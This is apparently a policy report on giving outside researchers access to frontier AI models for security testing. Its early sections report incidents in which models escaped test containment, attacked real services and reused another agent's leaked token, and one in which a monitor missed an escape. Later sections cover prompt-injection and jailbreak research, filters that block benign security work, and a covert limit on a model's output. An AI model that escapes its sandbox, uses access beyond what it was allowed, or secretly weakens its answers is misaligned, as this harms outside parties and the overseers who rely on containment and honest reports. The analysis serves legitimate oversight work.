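Of these measures, instructions in the prompt are probably the least dependable. When Anthropic (2026) replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, it made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so clear limits help with some models. But testers can't know in advance which models those are, so they have to rely on the network barrier.

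### Do the incidents count against outside access?

Developers hesitate to some extent because every additional organization that runs a model with reduced safeguards has to contain it, and one mistake can affect several developers. Irregular tested models for at least three developers, and models from all three escaped containment. A shared project would face the same risk.

Testing several companies' models side by side can also be dangerous. In AISI's incident, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. A shared project would have to isolate the models from one another as well as from the internet.

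But developers have also failed to contain models in their own tests. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When Anthropic reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic was also partly responsible for the cases at Irregular, because it had relied on a partner's environment without checking it properly.

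Outsiders were not obviously slower to notice incidents, either. AISI caught its incident in three days and published an account a week later, while Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest case. A handful of incidents can't establish who is safer, and AISI has a security team that a small research group would lack. But these were all failures to contain a model, and no account describes a tester stealing or leaking one, so the incidents strongly support common containment rules and only weakly support keeping tests in-house.

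No independent body currently enforces such rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* notes that no regulator checks whether a test environment is safe, and that outside testers work under contract to the companies they assess.

The incidents also came from one kind of work, in which models are told to attack something. A prompt injection test, by contrast, can use a simulated inbox with no internet connection. Rules that suit offensive cyber tests would be excessive for much of what a shared project does.

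The incidents may nevertheless have made developers more cautious. In September, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The timing suggests a link to the summer's events but doesn't prove one.

### Giving access without giving away the model

The most practical method is structured access through an API. A researcher logs in with a temporary account and might request the activations at one layer while the model processes a particular email. The developer's server checks that the account is allowed to make this request, runs the model, returns the result and records what happened. Charnock and colleagues recommend limiting each account to what its user needs and disabling it automatically when the access period ends.

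The developer can also cap how much data leaves its computers. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the interface releases at most one gigabyte a day, someone who found a way to smuggle out the weights would still need 1,000 days. But the cap would restrict honest researchers too. If a model has 100 layers and computes 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, its activations come to two megabytes per token, and the daily allowance would cover only 500 tokens. Researchers would have to run their analysis on the developer's computers and take out only the results.

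A cap like this does little to prevent distillation, which needs only the model's ordinary answers. The developer also has to build every function that researchers want, and it can normally see all their tests.

Some material, such as documents on how the filters work, is hard to put behind an interface. A developer can instead let screened and escorted visitors read it in a secure room on its premises, with their devices kept off wireless networks. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries do this routinely. A secure room works for a few people who need to read or discuss something, but it slows the sharing of findings among a large team and cannot support hundreds of thousands of automated test runs.

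Neither method hides the tests from the developer, so the developer can train its model to pass them. A shared project would also include attacks that work on competitors' models, and running them through one company's API would reveal them to that company.

A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a part of a computer whose hardware keeps even the machine's owner from reading what is inside. A test could work like this:

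1. The developer and the researchers agree on a program that will run the tests, and on what it may output.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the hardware signs a digital fingerprint of it.
3. Both sides check the fingerprint. If it matches the agreed program, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the researchers send their encrypted tests, with keys that only this enclave can use.
4. The program decrypts both, runs the tests and releases only the agreed results, such as the success rate of each attack.

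If the program also takes a fingerprint of the weights, the researchers can confirm that the model stayed the same throughout, even in a long experiment where the developer might replace it halfway.

Zero-knowledge proofs are another way to check this. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, then attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. But the developer still sees the questions, so this method doesn't keep the tests secret.

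None of this was ready for routine use on frontier models when Charnock and colleagues reviewed it in January 2026. They wrote that the tools probably had to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate, and that enclaves still required all parties to be online at the same time. A frontier model also runs on many chips, so the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them. Enclaves can also leak through side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Hurel and colleagues list these attacks as a possible route to model theft. Even the agreed results can reveal confidential information, as happened with OpenAI's API.

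Private tests also make it harder to monitor a dangerous model. A monitor could run inside the enclave and release only alarms, but it might miss dangerous behavior. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the transcripts of its incidents, those that review a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The live monitors that block actions caught such behavior reliably. An agreement would still have to specify who may read a run after an alarm, and that person would see some of the tests.

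For now, most projects would have to use a structured API and trust the developer not to study their tests. Enclaves might first be worth the effort for a small set of especially sensitive attacks.

### What access costs the developer

All these arrangements take up staff time. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control on their list and jointly responsible for most of the others. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may have no staff with the right experience, or that the staff who have it may be busy. Lawyers have to negotiate terms, engineers have to build the interface, and someone has to answer questions when a test breaks. Someone may also have to check that testers who work for several companies don't pass on what they learn.

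Close collaboration takes even more staff time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily communication and frequent technical sessions with the two government institutes during critical phases. Anthropic says this sustained work uncovers more complex flaws than a single evaluation. But testers want access to a new model shortly before release, when the staff who know it best are probably busiest. Longer tests can also delay the release.

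OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, with large differences between tasks. At that rate, monitoring would add about $12,000 to a developer's $60,000 share of the prompt-injection study sketched earlier. An engineer assigned to the project for several months would probably cost more than the $72,000 total.

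Charnock and colleagues suggest that each developer appoint one person to coordinate the work, and that both sides follow common standards so that they spend less time negotiating. A shared project could help with common standards, since several developers could accept the same security review of its staff and test environments instead of each requiring its own. Each developer would still have to build and maintain its own interface, which is a large expense if only one project uses it.

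## Why is ordinary paid access not enough, and what do programs for vetted researchers add?

A project could avoid most of these burdens by opening an ordinary paid account with each developer, which would be technically sufficient for some work, including a lot of prompt injection testing. But paying customers run into filters that block security work, and they have to accept terms that forbid many attacks on the models.

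### Filters that block legitimate work

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 as a restricted public version of Mythos. Two days later, The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026) reported that security researchers were among the loudest critics of Fable 5. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post.

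Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that separate AI systems, called classifiers, check every request for offensive hacking, a large part of biology and a few tasks in AI development, such as designing training infrastructure. If a classifier flags a request, the Claude apps normally re-run it on a weaker Opus model and label the answer to show the switch. In the API, this fallback happens only if the customer has set it up. If someone tries to extract the model's reasoning, no model answers. Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity.

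The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A researcher who tests prompt injection has to plant hostile text in those places, so a classifier may stop the run before the attack reaches the model. Suppose a researcher runs an attack 1,000 times, the classifiers stop 600 runs, and the attack works in eight of the other 400. It then succeeds in 0.8% of all runs, but in 2% of those in which it reaches the model. The difference between the two rates shows how much the product depends on its classifiers, but the researcher can calculate the second rate only if they can see which runs were blocked.

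*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had secretly limited Fable 5's use for AI research, and reversed the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A hidden limit is worse for researchers than a refusal, because they may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do. Anthropic now says that users can see when the classifiers switch models, including for AI development.

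Developers limit ordinary access and vet researchers mainly because the same request could come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code".

Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It aims to block everything in the first two groups. To keep a "safety margin" around those requests, it also blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests and accepts that it will block some benign ones by mistake. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Benign requests include news and general descriptions of cyber activity, so Anthropic knowingly risked blocking an ordinary security blog post. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing (authorized break-ins that look for weaknesses) and exploit development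 (turning a flaw into a working attack). Anthropic expects to block both until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

This policy seems reasonable for a model that finds flaws few experts could find, but much of the burden falls on defenders. Other companies' restrictions also hinder them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates across frontier models, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its filters can block legitimate defensive work.

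Anthropic charges for requests that its classifiers block as AI development, biology or attempts to copy the model, even if the customer gets no output. It does this to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive, but researchers whose study triggers these classifiers thousands of times would also have to pay. Anthropic doesn't charge for cyber requests that its classifiers block before any output.

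### What the terms forbid

A researcher who gets past the filters may be breaking the contract. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" but don't explain how that differs from safety testing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization". The acceptable use policy of SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, prohibits jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection. Only members of an official red team and people with the company's written consent may circumvent its safeguards. An undated xAI customer agreement also forbids using tools to benchmark its services.

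All three companies reserve the right to cut off users who break the rules. OpenAI lets those users appeal. Anthropic can also slow an account down, and it forbids banned users to return through another account. Anthropic says that running into a block isn't by itself evidence of a violation, so an occasional accident shouldn't endanger an account, but thousands of automated jailbreak attempts are harder to explain as an accident.

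The terms are especially awkward for research across companies. Anthropic forbids using Claude to circumvent the safeguards or terms of other services. If a project used Claude to write jailbreaks for an OpenAI model without asking anyone, it could break both companies' rules with the same experiment. Automated attack research therefore needs permission from the developer of the attacking model as well as the developer of the target. (The companies also restrict the use of a model's answers to train other models, which can affect work on defenses.)

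It is unclear how often developers enforce these rules against researchers. In a February 2025 Stanford policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues wrote that companies often obstruct safety research through their terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. Even without a suspension, researchers may avoid certain topics or systems for fear of losing their accounts.

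Account suspensions are more likely to disrupt a comparison of several companies' models than a study of one, because losing access to any one company's models leaves the comparison incomplete. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of suspending the project's account during the study, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

### Programs for approved defenders

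Developers have responded to the complaints about blocked work with vetted-access programs, which give approved users stronger or less restricted models. OpenAI started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and OpenAI now runs the program under the name Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October 6. The members of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an earlier and more exclusive scheme, are moving into the highest of them. Google opened Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* in September. Here is what each offers:

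| Program | Who qualifies | Models | What changes | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organizations | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Fewer refusals in defensive work, such as malware analysis | The user, with credits for some |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organizations | Also GPT-6.2 Astra and special cyber models | Fewer refusals in advanced testing and vulnerability research | The user, with credits for some |
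| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organizations | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Looser cyber safeguards for defensive work | The user, on a paid plan |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, up to 75 users | Same | Also penetration testing and exploit development | The user |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, up to 25 users | Same | Also attacks on critical infrastructure, with its owner's authorization | The user |
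| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Selected companies and maintainers of critical software | Originally Mythos Preview | Use of a model the public could not get | Anthropic at first, then the user |
| Fairwind (Google) | Governments, critical infrastructure, major technology platforms | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Authorized threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis | Google Cloud customers |

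Anthropic gives individual researchers better access than OpenAI does. Those who qualify for Anthropic's Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 with looser cyber safeguards. OpenAI lets individuals apply only for Blue, which keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, so they have to choose between the newest model and a less restricted one.

Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked its author's work one morning and that Anthropic approved the author within three hours. The author thought the block was right and that early approvals depended on public work tied to a specific organization. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although Red Team decisions currently take longer. Specialized Access has no target time because Anthropic and the US government jointly review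 each applicant in depth.

For Red Team Access, an organization also has to confirm that it does background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. An earlier version of Anthropic's help article listed reasons for turning an organization down, including its legal environment, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and work done mainly for military or intelligence customers.

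Glasswing was the most generous program. It began in April 2026 with a dozen partners, including Anthropic itself and its competitor Google, and more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, when the company invited about 150 more organizations. Google's program has grown larger, with more than 650 partners according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026).

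Once the credits were used up, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At that price, an agent run that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 would cost $3.75, and one developer's 120,000 runs in the prompt injection study would cost $450,000 instead of $60,000. Discounts for repeated input could lower this considerably, but a project can't assume that the strongest models will cost the same as ordinary ones.

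OpenAI offers the most money. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidized access, and its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, critical infrastructure organizations and open-source maintainers to apply. A nonprofit research project might qualify, but the form includes a question about what the applicant's organization protects, which doesn't quite fit people who study models.

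The public descriptions of Daybreak, the Cyber Verification Program and Fairwind don't explain what members may publish. Anthropic's applicants also accept separate program terms, which could restrict publication even if the description doesn't. Glasswing's agreements restricted disclosure. In May, Anthropic began letting partners tell outsiders about threats they had found, after a member of Congress asked it to reconsider, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats*. Anthropic said the partners had originally asked for confidentiality. The change concerned threats to other people's systems and may not cover a paper on weaknesses in Mythos itself.

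### How much the programs unlock

OpenAI has measured how often its models complete requests for advanced security work, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with normal filters and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters around the model. OpenAI trained another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less and offers it only under Daybreak Red. It completed 95%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its refusals.

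Removing the filters made almost no difference in this test because the model itself still refused nearly everything. The test covers work that OpenAI intends for Red, so Blue may help much more with malware analysis or patching. But Blue would probably be little help to a project that needs a model to write working attacks.

Red Team Access and Daybreak Red therefore look quite good for research with models, but they involve some trade-offs. For example, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter and less detailed reports.

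For research on models, a specially trained version can be misleading. GPT-5.6-Cyber isn't the model that ordinary customers use, so researchers can learn little from its refusals about how well GPT-5.6 Sol would resist an attack. Blue is technically better suited for this research because it offers the same model customers use, without the filters, but that doesn't mean researchers are allowed to use it to study the model's own weaknesses.

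### Permission to attack software, but not the model

Most of these programs are for people who secure software. Anthropic's tiers cover tasks such as incident response, malware analysis and penetration testing, but research on Claude's own weaknesses isn't listed. The *Usage Policy* still applies in full. As the rules are written, an approved red team may use Mythos 5.2 to build a working exploit against its employer's network, but needs separate authorization to jailbreak the model itself.

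OpenAI's rules have much the same effect. Daybreak members may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they must still follow the usage policies. Google DeepMind mentions "academic research purposes", but the tasks it names are again threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis.

The programs also lift only some safeguards. Anthropic's program leaves the biology safeguards in place, so researchers who want to compare filters across several dangerous subjects would need further permissions.

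A shared project would also fit awkwardly into the application forms. Nonprofits and universities can apply for Red Team Access, but the evidence Anthropic lists is for in-house red teams, testing firms and government teams. For example, a testing firm can qualify with a recent credit for discovering a publicly cataloged software flaw, which a group that has only found flaws in language models may not have.

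The programs' rules also make it difficult for institutions to collaborate. Anthropic requires each organization to apply separately, and Google prohibits partners from sharing access. By default, Anthropic's approval covers only "internal use", which means work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent bug hunting. Work for customers needs another approval. If a shared project tested models on behalf of several developers, Anthropic might well treat those developers as customers.

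This focus makes sense given the developers' concerns. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it argued that other models would soon be as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, so defenders had to repair their software quickly. Research on the models' own weaknesses contributes less directly to that goal. Anthropic did suggest that an independent body of private and public organizations might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects. The organizers of a shared project on model security would have to persuade Anthropic to extend that idea to their work.

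Some programs have been for research on the models themselves. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to study its next frontier models before release. They could build new evaluations or show in a controlled demonstration how a model might cause serious harm. This is much closer to what a shared project needs, but OpenAI stopped taking applications on January 10, 2025. In the invitation, OpenAI did not promise reduced safeguards or funding, and it set no rules on publication.

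Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, are another option. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited experienced researchers to look for universal jailbreaks that could help someone use a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on many different requests. Anthropic also accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* announced a reward program for AI vulnerabilities.

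These programs reward finding what a developer urgently wants to fix, which can differ from what researchers want to learn. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks rates them from 0 to 4 by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. One example is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have received a high rating in December 2021 but would get a zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. That is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but the model does the same thing in both cases, so someone studying why safeguards fail would find the jailbreak equally interesting today.

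### Safe harbors

A researcher who can't get into a program might settle for a developer's promise not to punish them for their research. Longpre and colleagues proposed such a promise in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), after finding that none of the seven developers whose policies they examined offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. Klyman and colleagues, including several people from Longpre's group, presented it to policymakers in 2025.

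The proposal has two parts. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would promise not to suspend or slow down vetted researchers' accounts. Both would cover any flaw in a general-purpose system, including harmful answers that break a company's terms but not the law.

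Two American laws are the main legal concern. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to computers without authorization, and a company might argue that someone who broke its terms had no authorization. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Klyman and colleagues note that security researchers have already faced action under the first law and needed a special exemption from the second. In its dispute with the *New York Times*, OpenAI has alleged that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

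HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* describes a promise in which a company declares good-faith research to be authorized and protected from its own legal action. This removes much of the basis for claiming that the researcher broke in.

A company can waive only its own legal claims, though. It can't stop prosecutors, or a third party whose data a test exposes, from taking legal action. In 2022, the US Justice Department said it would no longer seek criminal charges under the computer fraud law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. That helps with federal prosecutors, but not with private lawsuits or other countries' courts.

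Researchers would still face some uncertainty about the company as well, because someone may decide only afterward whether they acted in good faith. They lose the protection if they broke the law or didn't take reasonable steps to disclose a flaw responsibly. Klyman and colleagues think these conditions answer the objection that criminals would pose as researchers, because a criminal could not meet them. This answer works fairly well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for accounts, since a company has to decide right away whether to stop someone who appears to be extracting instructions for a weapon. To protect accounts, Klyman and colleagues therefore suggest that credible outsiders review researchers in advance, or at least examine suspensions that seem unfair.

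Even a complete safe harbor would only protect researchers who attack a model they can already reach. The developer wouldn't have to give them unreleased models, activations or a version without filters. A safe harbor probably wouldn't have helped Palmiotti, because a classifier's refusal isn't a penalty against an account. But researchers would need the company's favor much less, because a legal safe harbor covers anyone who follows the rules. In a vetted-access program, the company chooses who takes part and can normally withdraw its approval.

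### Which promises developers have made

In February 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta offered legal protection for traditional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts. Klyman and colleagues found that this protection generally didn't cover research on the safety of the models' answers. Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether someone was acting in good faith.

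In response to a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model issues research" and, in limited cases, to academic research on model safety. Cohere, a smaller developer, allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its API if researchers disclosed their findings, but made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic had created a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which protected a narrower kind of work than OpenAI's safe harbor.

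In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise of legal protection for AI research. It could spare a shared project from negotiating different legal language with every company, but it protects researchers only at companies that have adopted it.

Under their current terms, Anthropic and SpaceXSI require permission before anyone tries to get past their safeguards. OpenAI's usage policies allow case-by-case exceptions for specific partners but contain no general exception for good-faith research. Its earlier promise on "model issues research" may still protect some of that work, but a researcher would be wise to ask OpenAI which document takes precedence before starting.

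## How does competition get in the way, and what could persuade developers to join?

A developer that trusts an outside tester may still refuse access if the tester also works for its competitors. The results could make the developer look worse than a rival, or give the rival useful information. Its lawyers may worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The developer might also prefer to let its competitors pay for the research.

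### Rankings and know-how

A project that runs the same attacks on every model produces a ranking, even if that isn't its purpose. The Gray Swan contest published attack success rates by model name, and sales staff can easily use such figures against a competitor. A developer that expects to finish last therefore has a reason to stay out. If it does, another developer will expect to finish last and have the same reason to stay out.

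Developers with good results want them published, though, and customers may then wonder why other companies are missing. Fear of rankings doesn't always keep developers away, since several helped to run the contest and Reflection cited it in its own technical report. But the contest tested released models. A bad result for an unreleased model could spoil its launch, so developers will probably be more nervous about having one tested.

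METR has avoided comparing developers with one another. A shared project could do the same by giving each developer its own results in private and publishing only combined figures. Customers would then lack the information they need to choose the safer product, and developers would face less pressure to improve.

Know-how is harder to control, because researchers carry it in their heads. A researcher who has worked with a developer's internal systems may know that the developer spent months on a filter design and gave up. The researcher might reveal this just by advising a competitor against the design, which could save the competitor months of work. A confidentiality agreement forbids this disclosure, but the first developer would have trouble proving that it had happened.

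The risk depends on what researchers can access. Prompt injection tests through an ordinary API reveal little that customers can't see, while access to filter thresholds and training methods reveals much more. A project could assign a separate team to each developer's internals and let another group compare only the attacks and their success rates. This would cost more and make it harder to notice when two developers had made the same mistake in training. Finding such mistakes is one of the main reasons to have a shared project.

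### Terms against building competing models

Developers commonly forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. They are especially worried about distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed information in 2026 about large-scale distillation by Chinese developers. White House official Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model.

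Security research produces the kind of material that distillation needs. In the prompt injection study sketched earlier, each developer's model would complete 120,000 runs. If it writes 10,000 tokens per run, that comes to 1.2 billion tokens, much of it showing an agent at work. A competitor could probably gain something by training a model on it.

If the project gives one developer the transcripts of another's model so that it can train its own model to resist the same attacks, that developer would be training on a competitor's answers, which such terms are meant to prevent. The case is less clear for a filter trained on the transcripts, which isn't itself a rival chatbot but may protect one.

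The project can avoid part of the problem by sharing the attacks but not the models' answers, as long as people wrote the attacks. Attacks written by a model are themselves model answers, so the project would need written permission to use them for defense work. Even with that permission, an American developer that believes Moonshot copied its model may not want to share a project with Moonshot.

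### Which cooperation antitrust law endangers

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se", without asking whether they did harm in the particular case. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

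Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied these rules to cooperation among AI developers:

| What developers might do | Likely position under US law |
| --- | --- |
| Test one another's models, or develop models for testing together | Probably lawful |
| Share reports of incidents | Probably lawful |
| Exchange research that reveals prices or release dates | Risky, because it can help them collude |
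| Pause development independently, with no agreement | Little risk |
| Agree to pause or delay models | Considerable risk of per se illegality |
| Agree on prices, even to pay for safety work | Per se illegal |
| Agree that one serves businesses and another consumers | Per se illegal |

Most of what a shared project does falls in the first two rows. But Felstead also discusses a proposal in which every developer separately hires the same auditor and promises to pause certain work if any developer's model fails a test. The developers sign no contract with each other, but one developer's failed test would reduce another's output, so a court might treat the arrangement as a coordinated restriction. A shared project should therefore report its findings and let each developer decide how to handle its own releases.

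Unreleased models need extra care because a competitor that sees one may be able to infer when it will come out and what it will do. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust concerns may limit joint work on such models, and notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only released ones. An independent project has an advantage because it can receive unreleased models from several developers without showing any developer's model to the others.

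Safety may also be a weaker defense in court than it sounds. The rule of reason is about competition, and one antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that a Supreme Court precedent may prevent courts from weighing other kinds of benefit against harm to competition. A project would do better to argue that joint testing improves every developer's products and leaves developers free to compete than to rely on the claim that safety justifies some loss of competition.

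### Existing protection for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason. If the venture notifies the government, its members can also limit their liability to actual damages, instead of the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim. The act doesn't protect agreements that restrict sales, and it generally excludes exchanges of price information.

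Just Security considers this law mostly unsuitable for AI security because researchers need to contact each other quickly, without a formal contract. That objection is fair when an engineer has just found a flaw and wants to call a competitor, but it matters much less for a shared project, which would have contracts anyway. Felstead thinks joint work on attack-testing methods would probably qualify.

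The developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A reply can take months, and the department may decline to answer or change its mind later. Developers also lack general guidance, because the Justice Department and the FTC (Federal Trade Commission) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026, the two agencies asked for comments on a replacement.

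### How much the law really stops

Company lawyers have reason to be cautious even when cooperation is probably legal, because private plaintiffs can sue even if the government doesn't object. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the former xAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. In one, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs present this as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

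The suit is about the pace of development, not joint testing. But the complaint also draws on OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. OpenAI was describing partnerships on safety, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). A lawyer who reads the complaint might well advise a company to say less about such work, or do less of it.

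A Just Security article calls antitrust fears "a central factor" in the lack of cooperation, partly because employees of leading developers often say so in private. The people who wrote it helped shape a bill on the subject, so they aren't neutral, and antitrust is also a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to help its rivals. The best counterexample is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have exchanged jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities under existing law. But the Forum's director told Congress that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation. Antitrust law, or fear of it, seems to allow developers to share flaws but discourage them from acting together against outsiders.

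The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would give more certainty. It would exempt information and assistance that two or more organizations exchange in good faith to address certain AI security risks. "Assistance" includes software, data and staff, so it could plausibly cover access to a model. Recipients of assistance would need internal controls against using it for other purposes, and companies that claimed the exemption would have to prove their good faith.

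The exemption might not cover all of a shared project's work, though. The listed risks include weapons, serious damage to critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. A vulnerability counts only if it creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes, or if one of those countries benefits from or directs its use. A prompt injection that makes an assistant leak someone's private email probably wouldn't qualify. Research on it could still be lawful, but the bill wouldn't add any certainty that it is.

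Google supports the bill, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). Senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But the companies' own request for a broad exemption, which would let them slow development together, has made the subject more contentious. The Trump administration dismissed that request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked about coordinated slowdowns opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies.

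A shared project has little reason to join this fight. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The project could start with written contracts that leave prices and releases alone, and ask for a business review while it works on released models. (A project with members outside the United States would need advice on their competition laws as well.)

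### Why each developer might wait for the others

Even if antitrust law were no obstacle, developers might hold back because research on shared weaknesses also helps companies that didn't pay for it. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, makes the general point that firms usually can't capture the full value of basic discoveries, and that joint ventures can reduce this problem.

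Suppose four developers are deciding whether to join the project. Each one that joins gives up 5 units of value in money, staff time and access, and its participation produces findings worth 3 units to every developer, including itself. If all four join, each receives findings worth 12 and nets 7. If one stays out while the other three join, it receives findings worth 9 and gives up nothing, so it does better by staying out. The same reasoning applies to every developer, however many others join, because joining always means giving up 5 to receive an extra 3. So nobody joins, and everyone gets 0.

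The project can change this by giving its findings only to members, so that an outsider gets 0. The last column of the table shows a compromise in which the project warns outsiders about flaws, and the warnings are worth half as much as the full findings.

| Other developers already in | Join | Stay out, findings public | Stay out, findings for members only | Stay out, but receive warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
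| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

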